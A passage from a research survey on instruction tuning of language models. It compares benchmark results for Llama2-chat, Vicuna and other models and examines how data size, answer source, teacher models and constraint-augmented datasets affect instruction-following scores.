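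Llama2-chat tended to answer Chinese users in English. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave the 70-billion-parameter version 200 Chinese prompts and checked every line of its answers with a language detector. Only 10.5% of the answers were entirely in Chinese, and the team attributes the low scores of Llama models to a preference for English. An answer failed if even one line was in another language, so the failed answers were not necessarily all in English. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a later Meta model, both scored 99.0% on the same test.

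The same habit appears when a user asks for an answer in a particular language. A small group of IFEval prompts do this, and *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports results by type of constraint. At 13 billion parameters, Llama2-chat met 26% of the language constraints and Vicuna-V1.5 met 94%.

If English answers were the main reason for Llama2-chat's low CELLO score, it should have lost most on the criteria that look for Chinese phrases. The scores at 7 billion parameters largely follow this pattern:

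| Criterion | Llama2-chat | Vicuna-V1.5 | LinkSoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 0.598 | 0.756 | 0.662 |
| Input-dependent query | 0.294 | 0.536 | 0.623 |
| Task-prescribed phrases | 0.306 | 0.698 | 0.662 |
| Count limit | 0.686 | 0.599 | 0.603 |

Llama2-chat scored less than half as high as Vicuna on task-prescribed phrases, but on count limits its three sizes scored higher than every other open model, including Vicuna. It also did well on structured input, where an answer may be a path through a file or a piece of copied text. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 0.753 on these tasks, above GPT-4's 0.727. These results make a general inability to follow complex instructions unlikely.

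This evidence is still indirect, because refusals, misread Chinese or copied input could also lower the phrase scores. The code repository *CELLO* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) includes the models' answers, so counting the English ones could show how much of the loss comes from answering in English.

A different bias may have favored Vicuna and OpenChat. To make the lists for input-dependent queries, He and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each instruction and pick out the key phrases in its answer. Three people then checked the phrases and added others. Vicuna and OpenChat were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. A model trained to write like ChatGPT may be more likely to use the same phrases as GPT-4, and would then score higher than an equally correct model with a different style.

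### RLHF and the low score of Llama2-chat

The Llama2-chat models are the only ones the results table lists with RLHF, and they are near the bottom. They had a great deal of it. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons of answers and fitted one reward model to judgments of helpfulness and another to judgments of safety. But the table doesn't show that RLHF harms instruction-following, because Llama2-chat's instruction data also differed from every other model's. CELLO did not include the version of Llama2-chat from just before RLHF, so any effect of RLHF can't be separated from the effect of the instruction data.

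English tests help to separate the language problem from the rest. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, tested many of the same models on 820 instructions with one to five constraints. For the 13-billion models, the results compare as follows, with CELLO's scores multiplied by 100 and the other two rows showing the percentage of prompts with every constraint met:

| Benchmark | Main language | Llama2-chat 13B | Vicuna-V1.5 13B | Gap |
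|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELLO | Chinese | 40.2 | 69.9 | 29.7 |
| FollowBench | English | 49.2 | 51.1 | 1.9 |
| IFEval | English | 29.9 | 42.3 | 12.4 |

The gap is widest on the Chinese benchmark, even though partial credit would normally narrow it. On FollowBench, Llama2-chat scored 46.3% at 7 billion parameters and Vicuna scored 42.4%. Vicuna led at both sizes when instructions had one constraint, but with five constraints Llama2-chat led by 35.3% to 23.9% at 7 billion parameters and by 38.1% to 34.0% at 13 billion. If RLHF had made Llama2-chat worse at handling many constraints together, one would expect Vicuna's lead to grow as constraints were added.

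IFEval is less favorable to Llama2-chat, which scored 12 points below Vicuna. The language prompts account for at most about 4 of those points. Vicuna also did better on capitalization and on required openings and endings, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama2-chat never obeyed a ban on commas. Llama2-chat's lower format score on CELLO may reflect a similar weakness. Meta's model had some trouble with precise rules, which could have come from its instruction data, its preference training or both.

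RLHF can make a model worse at a skill. Meta found that the third of its five successive RLHF versions was worse at writing rhyming lines than the earlier ones. The team had been training each version only on the best answers from the version before. The problem largely went away when it brought back the best answers from all earlier versions, so the loss came from the choice of training data within RLHF. Similarly, Marchisio and colleagues found that preference training can reduce unwanted language switching if the data are multilingual.

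### What an uncontrolled comparison can establish

Vicuna scored 0.641 without extra Chinese pretraining, so the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base can support at least that score and cannot be what limited Llama2-chat to 0.385. Something after pretraining made a large difference, so the claim by He and colleagues holds in a broad form. Whatever caused the differences, the results were also useful to anyone choosing a model for Chinese text in 2023.

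Comparing finished models cannot show which part of their later training caused the differences in scores. Vicuna and OpenChat were both trained on ShareGPT data and without RLHF, so either the data or the absence of RLHF could explain their high scores.

The 2024 paper by He and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. The team further trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama2-chat, which had already been through RLHF, on 10,000 ShareGPT conversations and 1,467 instructions, most with three to five constraints. Instruction tuning on corrected answers raised its CELLO score from 40.2 to 56.1. A combination of DPO and instruction tuning on the same instructions raised it only to 44.2. The ShareGPT conversations may have caused part of either gain, perhaps by teaching the model to reply in Chinese, but they cannot easily explain the 12-point difference between the two versions, because both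 were trained on them.

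## One base, different instruction data: amount and source

Sample counts did not explain the CELLO scores of the Llama 2 chat models, but those models also differed in many other ways. Studies that fine-tuned the same base on datasets of different sizes and from different sources give a better idea of how much instruction data a model needs and who should write the answers.

### The claim that 1,000 examples are enough

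In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated the answer from the model, also called LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that DaVinci003 had answered.

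The team explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it only which format to use with users. If so, a small dataset should be enough. In a further test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave. With 2,000 examples, however, filtering out poor answers raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

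The same paper has evidence that a few examples of the right kind can matter a lot, even when the total amount of data hardly changes. The original 1,000 examples included no conversations, and in test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. In another experiment, the model could write text with a complex structure when its training data included six particular examples, but not without them.

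LIMA was not a strong test of complex instructions. Its test prompts averaged about 30 tokens, so few could have included a list of constraints, and the crowd workers gave only an overall preference.

### A thousand examples against twenty thousand

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, tested the claim on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese, on ten English datasets. Three of the datasets contain general instructions (Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat), two contain programming tasks and two contain mathematics. The other three come from FLAN, which rewrites older language-processing tests as instructions. Of the 1,070 training runs, 1,059 finished. Most used about 1,000 examples for ten passes through the data, either updating all the weights or using LoRA.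 The main results cover only ten of the base models because of technical problems in testing the other two.

For three base models (OLMo, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp), the team compared 1,000 instruction examples with 20,000. The larger sets gave no consistent gain. The comparison could not include LIMA because the version they used has only 1,330 examples.

At equal dataset size, Alpaca and UltraChat improved most benchmarks, LIMA improved them less, and FLAN made most of them worse. This is some evidence against the view that small datasets work because they are carefully curated. It doesn't refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, though, because 1,000 Alpaca examples were apparently enough too.

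The best data also depended on the base model. Two datasets could have similar effects on one base model and conflicting effects on another, so a dataset that works well on Llama 3 may be a poor choice for Qwen2.5. The relationships between benchmarks were much more stable across base models.

Harada and colleagues then looked for a property of the data that predicts the gains. The best one they found was perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer $y$ with $N$ tokens to an instruction $x$,

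$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right)$$

The perplexity is 2 if the base gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. In many combinations of base and benchmark, datasets with lower perplexity under the base produced larger gains. The length of the examples predicted gains less well. Similarity between the training data and the benchmark barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.11 that could easily be due to chance.

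The perplexity result comes from only ten datasets, which also differ in other ways. The FLAN examples on factual knowledge average 22 words. A one-word answer gives a model little text to predict from, so it may well have high perplexity, and training on many such answers could also make a model too terse for most benchmarks. In that case, the format of the answers would explain both the high perplexity and the poor results.

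The team also measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights in each layer of the network. The weights moved most in the upper layers, near the output, but the changes that best tracked improvement were about 60% of the way from input to output. From roughly that depth on, the model's internal representations of the training prompts varied along more dimensions than before fine-tuning. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether training the middle layers alone would be enough to produce the improvement.

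For complex instructions, the main weakness is the choice of benchmarks. Ten of the 12 test mathematics, programming, factual knowledge or examination questions. The other two, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, test instruction-following, but GPT-4o judges each answer as a whole. None of the 12 includes a specific check for word count or commas.

### Selected subsets and IFEval

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, two researchers at the University of Memphis fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on two datasets. Alpaca-GPT4 has 52,002 instructions with answers by GPT-4. WizardLM has instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder, and it had 70,000 examples before the researchers filtered it. They trained each base model on each full dataset and on 10% subsets picked by five selection methods.

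Their own method looks for examples that make other examples easier. It starts from a measure called instruction-following difficulty:

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

where $\text{PPL}(y)$ is the perplexity of the answer without its instruction. The influence of a candidate example $a$ on a related example $b$ is the drop in difficulty when $a$ comes first in the prompt:

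$$\text{ICI}_{a \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

Suppose the answer to $b$ has a perplexity of 8 by itself, 4 after its instruction, and 3.2 when the candidate comes before the instruction. The difficulty falls from 0.5 (4/8) to 0.4 (3.2/8), so the influence is 0.1. The method averages the influence over five related examples, giving more weight to those least similar to the candidate. It then picks the candidates with the highest averages and skips near-duplicates.

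The table compares this method's subsets with the full data. Each IFEval score is the average of the benchmark's four measures, and MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

| Base and dataset | IFEval, full | IFEval, 10% | MT-Bench, full | MT-Bench, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 4.30 | 4.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 51.2 | 4.75 | 5.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 3.80 | 4.18 |
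| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.4 | 3.97 | 4.40 |

In all four settings, the subset did better on MT-Bench and worse on IFEval. The subset models also won more often than they lost when GPT-4.1-mini compared the answers directly. With Llama 3.1 and Alpaca-GPT4, for example, their win rate was 21.5 percentage points higher than their loss rate. The subsets chosen by the other four selection methods also did worse than the full data on IFEval every time. The researchers conclude that instruction-following depends more on the amount of data than other abilities do.

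The evidence for this is suggestive, but some of the gaps are small. Llama 3.1 trained on the best WizardLM subset scored 52.1, about a point below its score with the full data, and that difference is well within IFEval's sampling error. The 20 comparisons also involve just four models trained on full data, so they are far from independent.

The models trained on full datasets also received much more training. Every run made three passes through its data with 64 examples per update, which comes to about 2,440 updates for all of Alpaca-GPT4 and 244 for a tenth of it. A model trained on a subset might have done better on IFEval with more passes.

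The amount of data does not fully explain the differences in scores. Llama 3.1 models trained on the five equal-sized subsets of Alpaca-GPT4 scored between 34.1 and 42.4 on IFEval, a wider range than the gap between the best subset and the full data. The IFEval comparison did not include a random 10% subset, which would have helped show how much of the loss came from having less data and how much from the selection.

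### Style and coverage

The two sets of results can both hold, because the Memphis study found both patterns in the same models. Training on smaller datasets produced answers that a judge rated at least as highly, while training on larger ones produced answers that met more constraints. Harada and colleagues measured instruction-following only with judges, so their finding that 20,000 examples were no better than 1,000 does not rule out a lower IFEval score with the smaller set.

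Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated style from ability more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on increasing numbers of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions in a fixed format. The model's formatting improved little after 100 examples, but its reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

They also trained one copy of the base on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 of the mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of new problems correctly, and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. A judge can evidently overlook a wrong answer because it favors a conversational style, and it could overlook a broken constraint for the same reason.

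Raghavendra and colleagues also tested several bases on IFEval after training on up to 5,000 or 15,000 instructions, depending on the dataset. Scores rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$. The pattern was less regular for IFEval than for mathematics or programming, but its direction matches the Memphis results. The gains in mathematics seem harder to reconcile with the results of Harada and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from more data on any kind of task. One likely reason for the difference is that Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested on problems from the same collection, while Harada and colleagues mostly did not.

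A plausible explanation for all this is that style and constraints differ in how often a dataset shows them. Every example in LIMA demonstrates the tone and layout of a helpful answer, so 1,000 examples give 1,000 lessons in style. A ban on commas might appear in one example out of 1,000. If a share $q$ of a large dataset contains some kind of constraint, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen examples contain none of it is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.001$:

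| Examples | Expected number with the constraint | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,200 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 52,000 | 52 | practically 0 |

A larger dataset may help because it covers more kinds of requirement. A set of 1,000 examples would miss many kinds altogether and show others only once. LIMA's 30 conversations fit this explanation well, and so does the large drop in Tülu 3's IFEval score when the developers left out the persona data. The smaller loss from cutting WizardLM to a tenth also fits, since each of its harder instructions probably contains more requirements.

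None of these studies counted the constraints in the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Longer training could explain some of the full datasets' advantage. The selection methods may also have favored examples with long, detailed answers, which would score well with a judge but teach the model little about word limits. A direct test would hold the number of updates fixed and vary only how many kinds of constraint the examples contain.

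### Twelve datasets on one base

Datasets of similar size can also have very different effects, depending on who wrote the answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base separately on 12 instruction datasets, seven of which are in the table. GSM tests grade-school mathematics, and the base scored 14.5% on it. The AlpacaEval column gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to DaVinci003's.

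| Dataset | Source of the answers | Average answer in tokens | GSM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 358 | 27.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant 1 | people | 213 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | DaVinci003 | 65 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| Dolly | people | 91 | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| CoT | existing tests, with reasoning by people | 53 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
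| Flan V2 | existing tests | 31 | 20.0 | 3.2 |

No dataset was best at everything. Training on CoT, which shows reasoning step by step, gave by far the highest mathematics score of any single dataset and one of the lowest AlpacaEval scores. Flan V2 gave the best score on a test of factual knowledge and the lowest on AlpacaEval. A mixture of seven datasets gave the best average across all the tests, although ShareGPT alone beat it by 14 points on AlpacaEval.

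The most informative comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which use the same instructions with answers from different models. Changing the source of the answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.9 to 63.1. Other abilities changed much less. The score for factual knowledge rose from 45.0 to 46.9, and the one for answering questions in many languages fell from 31.1 to 23.5.

GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long, which probably explains part of the AlpacaEval gain. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues do not think GPT-4 judges only by token count, since it performs well at other tasks, but the correlation makes its preferences hard to interpret.

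The study's 18 human raters, all researchers or students, sometimes disagreed with GPT-4. They marked an answer as acceptable only if it dealt with the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full mixture a win rate of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. The human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Human-written data may therefore be better than its AlpacaEval results suggest. The study did not test checked constraints, so it does not show which source is best for them.

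### Choosing examples by length

If judges rate long answers so highly, length might be an easy way to select training data. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. On about 1,000 test instructions, GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above those of a model trained on LIMA's data in 46.3% of cases and below them in 28.3%. Google's PaLM 2 also rated the long-answer model higher. Another model had earlier given most of these long examples only middling grades for quality.

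The obvious objection is that the judges were rewarding length. Zhao and colleagues made several checks:

- The two models' answers had similar average lengths, although LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as those from Alpaca.
- The team forced models trained on other selections of Alpaca to write at least 150 tokens. Both judges still preferred the long-answer model.
- People who had been told to ignore length preferred it to a model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons.

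Given these checks, length probably does not explain the whole advantage. But the last two checks did not involve LIMA, and the advantage over LIMA is not robust. On AlpacaEval 2, the long-answer model scored 3.2% and the LIMA model 2.7%, a difference within the sampling error. On MT-Bench, they scored 3.96 and 3.95. With Llama 2 13B as the base, the LIMA model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, 5.6% to 4.8%.

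Rewriting the answers helped more than selecting them. The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to criticize each of the 1,000 long answers and write a better one with the same content. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its answers became slightly shorter on average. The instructions and the number of examples were unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the rewritten answers.

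Selecting training data by length could make a model worse at following complex instructions, because a dataset's longest answers are unlikely to include many replies to "in fewer than 80 words" or "answer with one name". The resulting model might score well with a judge and still exceed word limits, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### Stronger models as teachers

Most developers now have a model write the answers, and many choose the strongest one available. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this choice gives better results. They had 19 open-weight models, the teachers, answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five small base models on each teacher's answers. They tested GPT-4 as a twentieth teacher on a second set of instructions. They scored each combination by averaging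 its win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A GPT model judges both benchmarks.

The table gives this average for seven of the teachers. Minitron is a 4-billion-parameter base that Nvidia made by shrinking Llama 3.1 8B.

| Teacher | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
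| Gemma 2 27B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.3 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

The teacher's family mattered more than its size. Llama 3.1 405B was a worse teacher than Gemma 2 9B for every base, including the two that descend from Llama models. Within families, Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B, and Qwen2.5 7B beat Qwen2.5 32B, each on four of the five bases. Xu, Jiang and colleagues call this the "larger models' paradox".

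Some of these differences are too small to mean much. When the team trained Minitron on four random samples of 80,000 instructions with the same teacher, the score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, and the real noise is probably greater because the samples overlapped heavily. The gaps between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B are at most 0.8 points, so they could be chance. The gaps of 1.4 to 1.7 points between the two Gemma teachers on the three largest bases are more convincing. The largest Qwen2.5 model was the best Qwen2.5 teacher in the table for every base, so a larger teacher is not always worse.

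GPT-4 was the worst of the seven teachers that the team compared on Minitron with the second set of instructions. Minitron scored 5.7 when it learned from GPT-4, against 16.2 with Qwen2.5 72B and 14.9 with Gemma 2 9B. The team suspects that the judges gave lower scores because Minitron learned to write shorter answers from GPT-4. If so, a user who wants short answers might rank these teachers differently.

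### Compatibility with the base

Xu, Jiang and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility. In their analogy, a good college textbook may be too hard for a child in primary school, and a large model's answers may be too hard for a small base. They combine quality and compatibility in a formula, the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and $L$ is the base's average loss on those answers before fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$, which the team sets to 3, controls how much a high loss counts against the teacher. If $L$ is averaged over tokens, it is the logarithm of perplexity.

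Suppose teacher A's answers have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 0.9, and teacher B's have a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.7. Then

$$\text{CAR}_A = \frac{12}{1 + 3 \times 0.9} \approx 3.24 \qquad\qquad \text{CAR}_B = \frac{11}{1 + 3 \times 0.7} \approx 3.55$$

The formula favors teacher B, although the reward model prefers teacher A's answers.

The way training weights each token could plausibly explain this. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability $p$, the push toward that token is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.95 for one with probability 0.05. If most of an answer is close to what the base would write, training mainly changes the few tokens where a good answer differs, such as a comma that must be left out. If the whole answer is unexpected, training also pushes the model toward unfamiliar wording and facts, which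 could disturb abilities that the base already had. Harada and colleagues interpret their perplexity result similarly, as a benefit of data that requires little new learning or unlearning.

Compatibility alone isn't enough, because the text a base model predicts most easily is often a bad answer. If a base model responds to an instruction with a list of similar instructions, it assigns that list a fairly high probability, but training on the list would teach the wrong behavior. The formula therefore also includes the reward.

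The reward accounts for nearly all of the formula's predictive power. To test the formula, the team ranked the 19 teachers by several measures and compared each ranking with the actual results using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Average rank correlation over five bases |
|---|---|
| Compatibility-Adjusted Reward | 0.889 |
| Reward alone | 0.871 |
| Instruction-following difficulty under the base | 0.837 |
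| Answer length | 0.590 |
| Perplexity under the base | 0.432 |

Adding compatibility improved the average by only 0.018, and most of this gain came from a single base, Qwen2.5 3B. With a weaker reward model, adding it slightly lowered the average, from 0.804 to 0.798. Perplexity alone predicted the results poorly, and for Qwen2.5 3B it had almost no relationship with them. Harada and colleagues found perplexity much more useful, but they compared datasets with different instructions and very different formats. All the teachers here answered the same instructions in the style of a chat assistant, so their responses differed less in ways that perplexity measures.

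Results are also mixed when a base model is trained on answers from its own instruction-tuned version, which should be especially easy for it to learn from. This version was the best teacher for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, with scores of 12.9 and 19.8. For Qwen2 1.5B, it was the second worst of the 19 teachers, with a score of 1.8, probably because its answers were poor. Answers sampled with more randomness also made slightly better training data, although they are normally less predictable.

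None of this shows which teacher is best for complex instructions. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both measure a judge's preference. A reward model is also trained on preferences, which may be one reason it predicts the results so accurately. A teacher whose answers score well with both the judge and the reward model could still often miss word limits, and a base model trained on those answers would learn to do the same, perhaps more easily if the answers resemble its own output.

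## Training instructions built with explicit constraints

Where ordinary instruction data rarely include constraints such as a word limit or a ban on commas, developers can add them. Several teams have automated this since 2023. Their models usually follow constraints better than models trained from the same base on ordinary conversations. But the teams often also used more examples, a stronger model to write the answers, or a round of DPO, and these changes account for a good part of the improvement.

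### Building one training pair

Suppose a developer starts from a plain request to write a notice that the Elm Street library will open on Sundays. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Add constraints. A program or a language model asks for exactly two sentences, fewer than 30 words, the word "families", no commas and at least three paragraphs.
2. Remove contradictions. Two sentences cannot fill three paragraphs, so the developer drops the paragraph rule.
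3. Generate an answer. A model writes "Good news, readers! The Elm Street library will open on Sundays. Bring your families!"
4. Check the answer. It has a comma and three sentences, so it fails.
5. Discard the failure and try again, until an answer passes or the developer gives up on the instruction.

The finished training pair might be:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| Write a notice that the Elm Street library will open on Sundays. Use exactly two sentences and fewer than 30 words. Include the word "families" and do not use commas. | The Elm Street library will open on Sundays. All families are welcome to come and read together. |

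Developers avoid contradictory constraints in different ways. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) draws between one and six constraints from 26 types and skips any that conflicts with one already chosen. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o choose from a list of types or propose its own, so that it never had to combine conflicting constraints.

Without a check, answers that break a constraint would go into the training data as examples to imitate. But checking shifts the data toward easy instructions. If answers meet each constraint 90% of the time, independently, 81% would pass with two constraints and only 43% with eight. Generating several answers per instruction reduces this bias. With four attempts at the eight-constraint instruction, at least one would pass about 89% of the time.

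### Where the constraints come from

The main methods differ in where they get their constraints and how they ensure that answers meet them. *WizardLM* (2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite the 52,000 Alpaca instructions over four rounds, applying one of six operations at random in each round. Five operations made the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, requiring more reasoning steps or adding input such as code. The sixth produced a new, rarer instruction in the same field. Each harder version could add only 10 to 20 words, so the difficulty rose gradually. Filters removed rewrites that added nothing, short answers containing "sorry" and a few other obvious failures, but none tested whether an answer met the added constraints.

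GPT-4 struggled to write instructions with many constraints in one go, so *Conifer* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) split the work into smaller tasks. GPT-4 rephrased each of 6,000 ShareGPT requests in at least three ways, listed constraints that would suit each version, and combined them into instructions at up to five levels of difficulty. It then dealt with conflicts between constraints and filtered out instructions that lacked context. *Conifer* placed the levels in one conversation, from easiest to hardest, so that the model being trained would practice a simple version before a complex one.

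Conifer also includes two kinds of feedback. In 977 examples, the answer includes an explanation of how it meets each format or number constraint. Another 2,327 examples each contain a difficult instruction, a model's answer, GPT-4's judgment of which constraints that answer broke, and a better answer by GPT-4.

*Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Crab, a dataset made by taking finished answers from existing datasets and adding constraints that the answers already meet to their instructions. If an answer has 170 words and no question marks, a script can add "between 150 and 200 words" and "no question marks" to the instruction. Scripts wrote six types of constraint, and Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote the rest and checked them against the answer. The 13,500 examples average 7.1 constraints each.

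This method only needs a model that can recognize seven constraints, not one that can meet them all at once. Mistakes still occur. One example in the paper requires every word to have at least 15 characters, but the answer begins with "One easy".

In *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed one requirement of an instruction at a time, whereas two instructions in *Conifer* or *WizardLM* usually differ in many ways. In one example, a user wants a polite 20-word text message asking a supervisor for leave. GPT-4 splits the request into its requirements, replaces "polite" with "casual" and puts the request back together. The answer to each version then serves as the rejected answer to the other, so the model can learn exactly what the changed word requires. The dataset, FGIV, has two versions. GPT-4 wrote new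 answers for one, and for the other it edited the original answer only where the changed requirement made this necessary.

An, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *ULTRAIF*, took their constraints from real requests. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct split ShareGPT requests into a simpler request, a constraint and a test question. For example, it might split a request for ten Chinese books, recommended in Shakespeare's tone, into:

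- the request "Recommend me ten Chinese books"
- the constraint "In Shakespeare's tone"
- the question "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?"

The team then trained a smaller model to do the reverse, turning a simple request into a more demanding one and writing a question to test the added demand. Applied repeatedly to new requests, this model adds a constraint each time. Another model writes several answers and uses the questions to decide which to keep. About 85% of the instruction-tuning candidates passed, compared with 20% for AutoIF, the method from *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, which relies on constraints that a program can check. Constraints taken from real requests may fit together better, but a model may also judge answers more leniently than a program does.

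### Gains on Mistral 7B

The first good results for WizardLM's data came from human raters. Its developers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 examples and compared the resulting model with Vicuna, which was trained from the same base model on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the WizardLM developers' own 218 test instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's 80 test instructions.

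That advantage largely disappeared when Sun and colleagues measured how well models followed constraints. The table shows their results and those of Qi and colleagues for Mistral 7B. IFEval scores are prompt-level and loose, and FollowBench scores are the share of prompts where the model met every constraint. Both teams used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, for DPO.

| Instruction data | IFEval | FollowBench | IFEval after DPO | FollowBench after DPO |
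|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 43.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 47.7 |
| ShareGPT + WizardLM | 44.0 | 40.7 | not tested | not tested |
| ShareGPT + Conifer | 50.8 | 44.9 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| ShareGPT + Conifer, rerun | 49.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| ShareGPT + Crab | 51.6 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 49.4 |

Before DPO, Conifer and Crab raised IFEval scores by 6 to 8 points but FollowBench scores by at most about 2 points, which is within sampling error. The IFEval gain also depends on the base model. With Llama 2 13B, adding Conifer raised the IFEval score only from 47.1 to 47.5, although the FollowBench score rose from 42.4 to 47.0.

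Qi and colleagues reran Conifer on Mistral 7B version 0.3, the base used for Crab, because Conifer's developers had not said which version they used. Crab's lead on IFEval after DPO shrank from 5.4 points to 2.8, which is too little to show that Crab's data are better.

Ren and colleagues later listed IFEval scores of 52.3 for Conifer and 57.7 for Crab. These exactly match the figures in the original papers, so they were probably copied and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The same table gives ComplexBench scores of 48.1 for Conifer and 59.0 for Crab, which appear in neither original paper. These scores suggest that Crab is better at following instructions that combine constraints in more complicated ways. But the IFEval score of 52.3 belongs to the original Conifer model, so the version of Mistral could explain part of the ComplexBench gap too.

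Yang and colleagues started from finished chat models, not base models, so their results show what FGIV adds to existing post-training. Training with the edited answers raised the IFEval scores of all six chat models by 3 to 12 points. Mistral 7B Instruct's score, for example, rose from 43.3 to 48.2.

### UltraIF and Meta's own Instruct model

An and colleagues compared several methods on the Llama 3.1 8B base with roughly equal amounts of data. The FollowBench scores here are soft accuracy, and the LiveBench scores are for that benchmark's instruction-following tasks.

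| Training | Examples | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | LiveBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10,000 | 44.0 | 54.3 | 33.2 | 59.6 |
| WizardLM's method | 10,000 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 44.9 | 43.9 |
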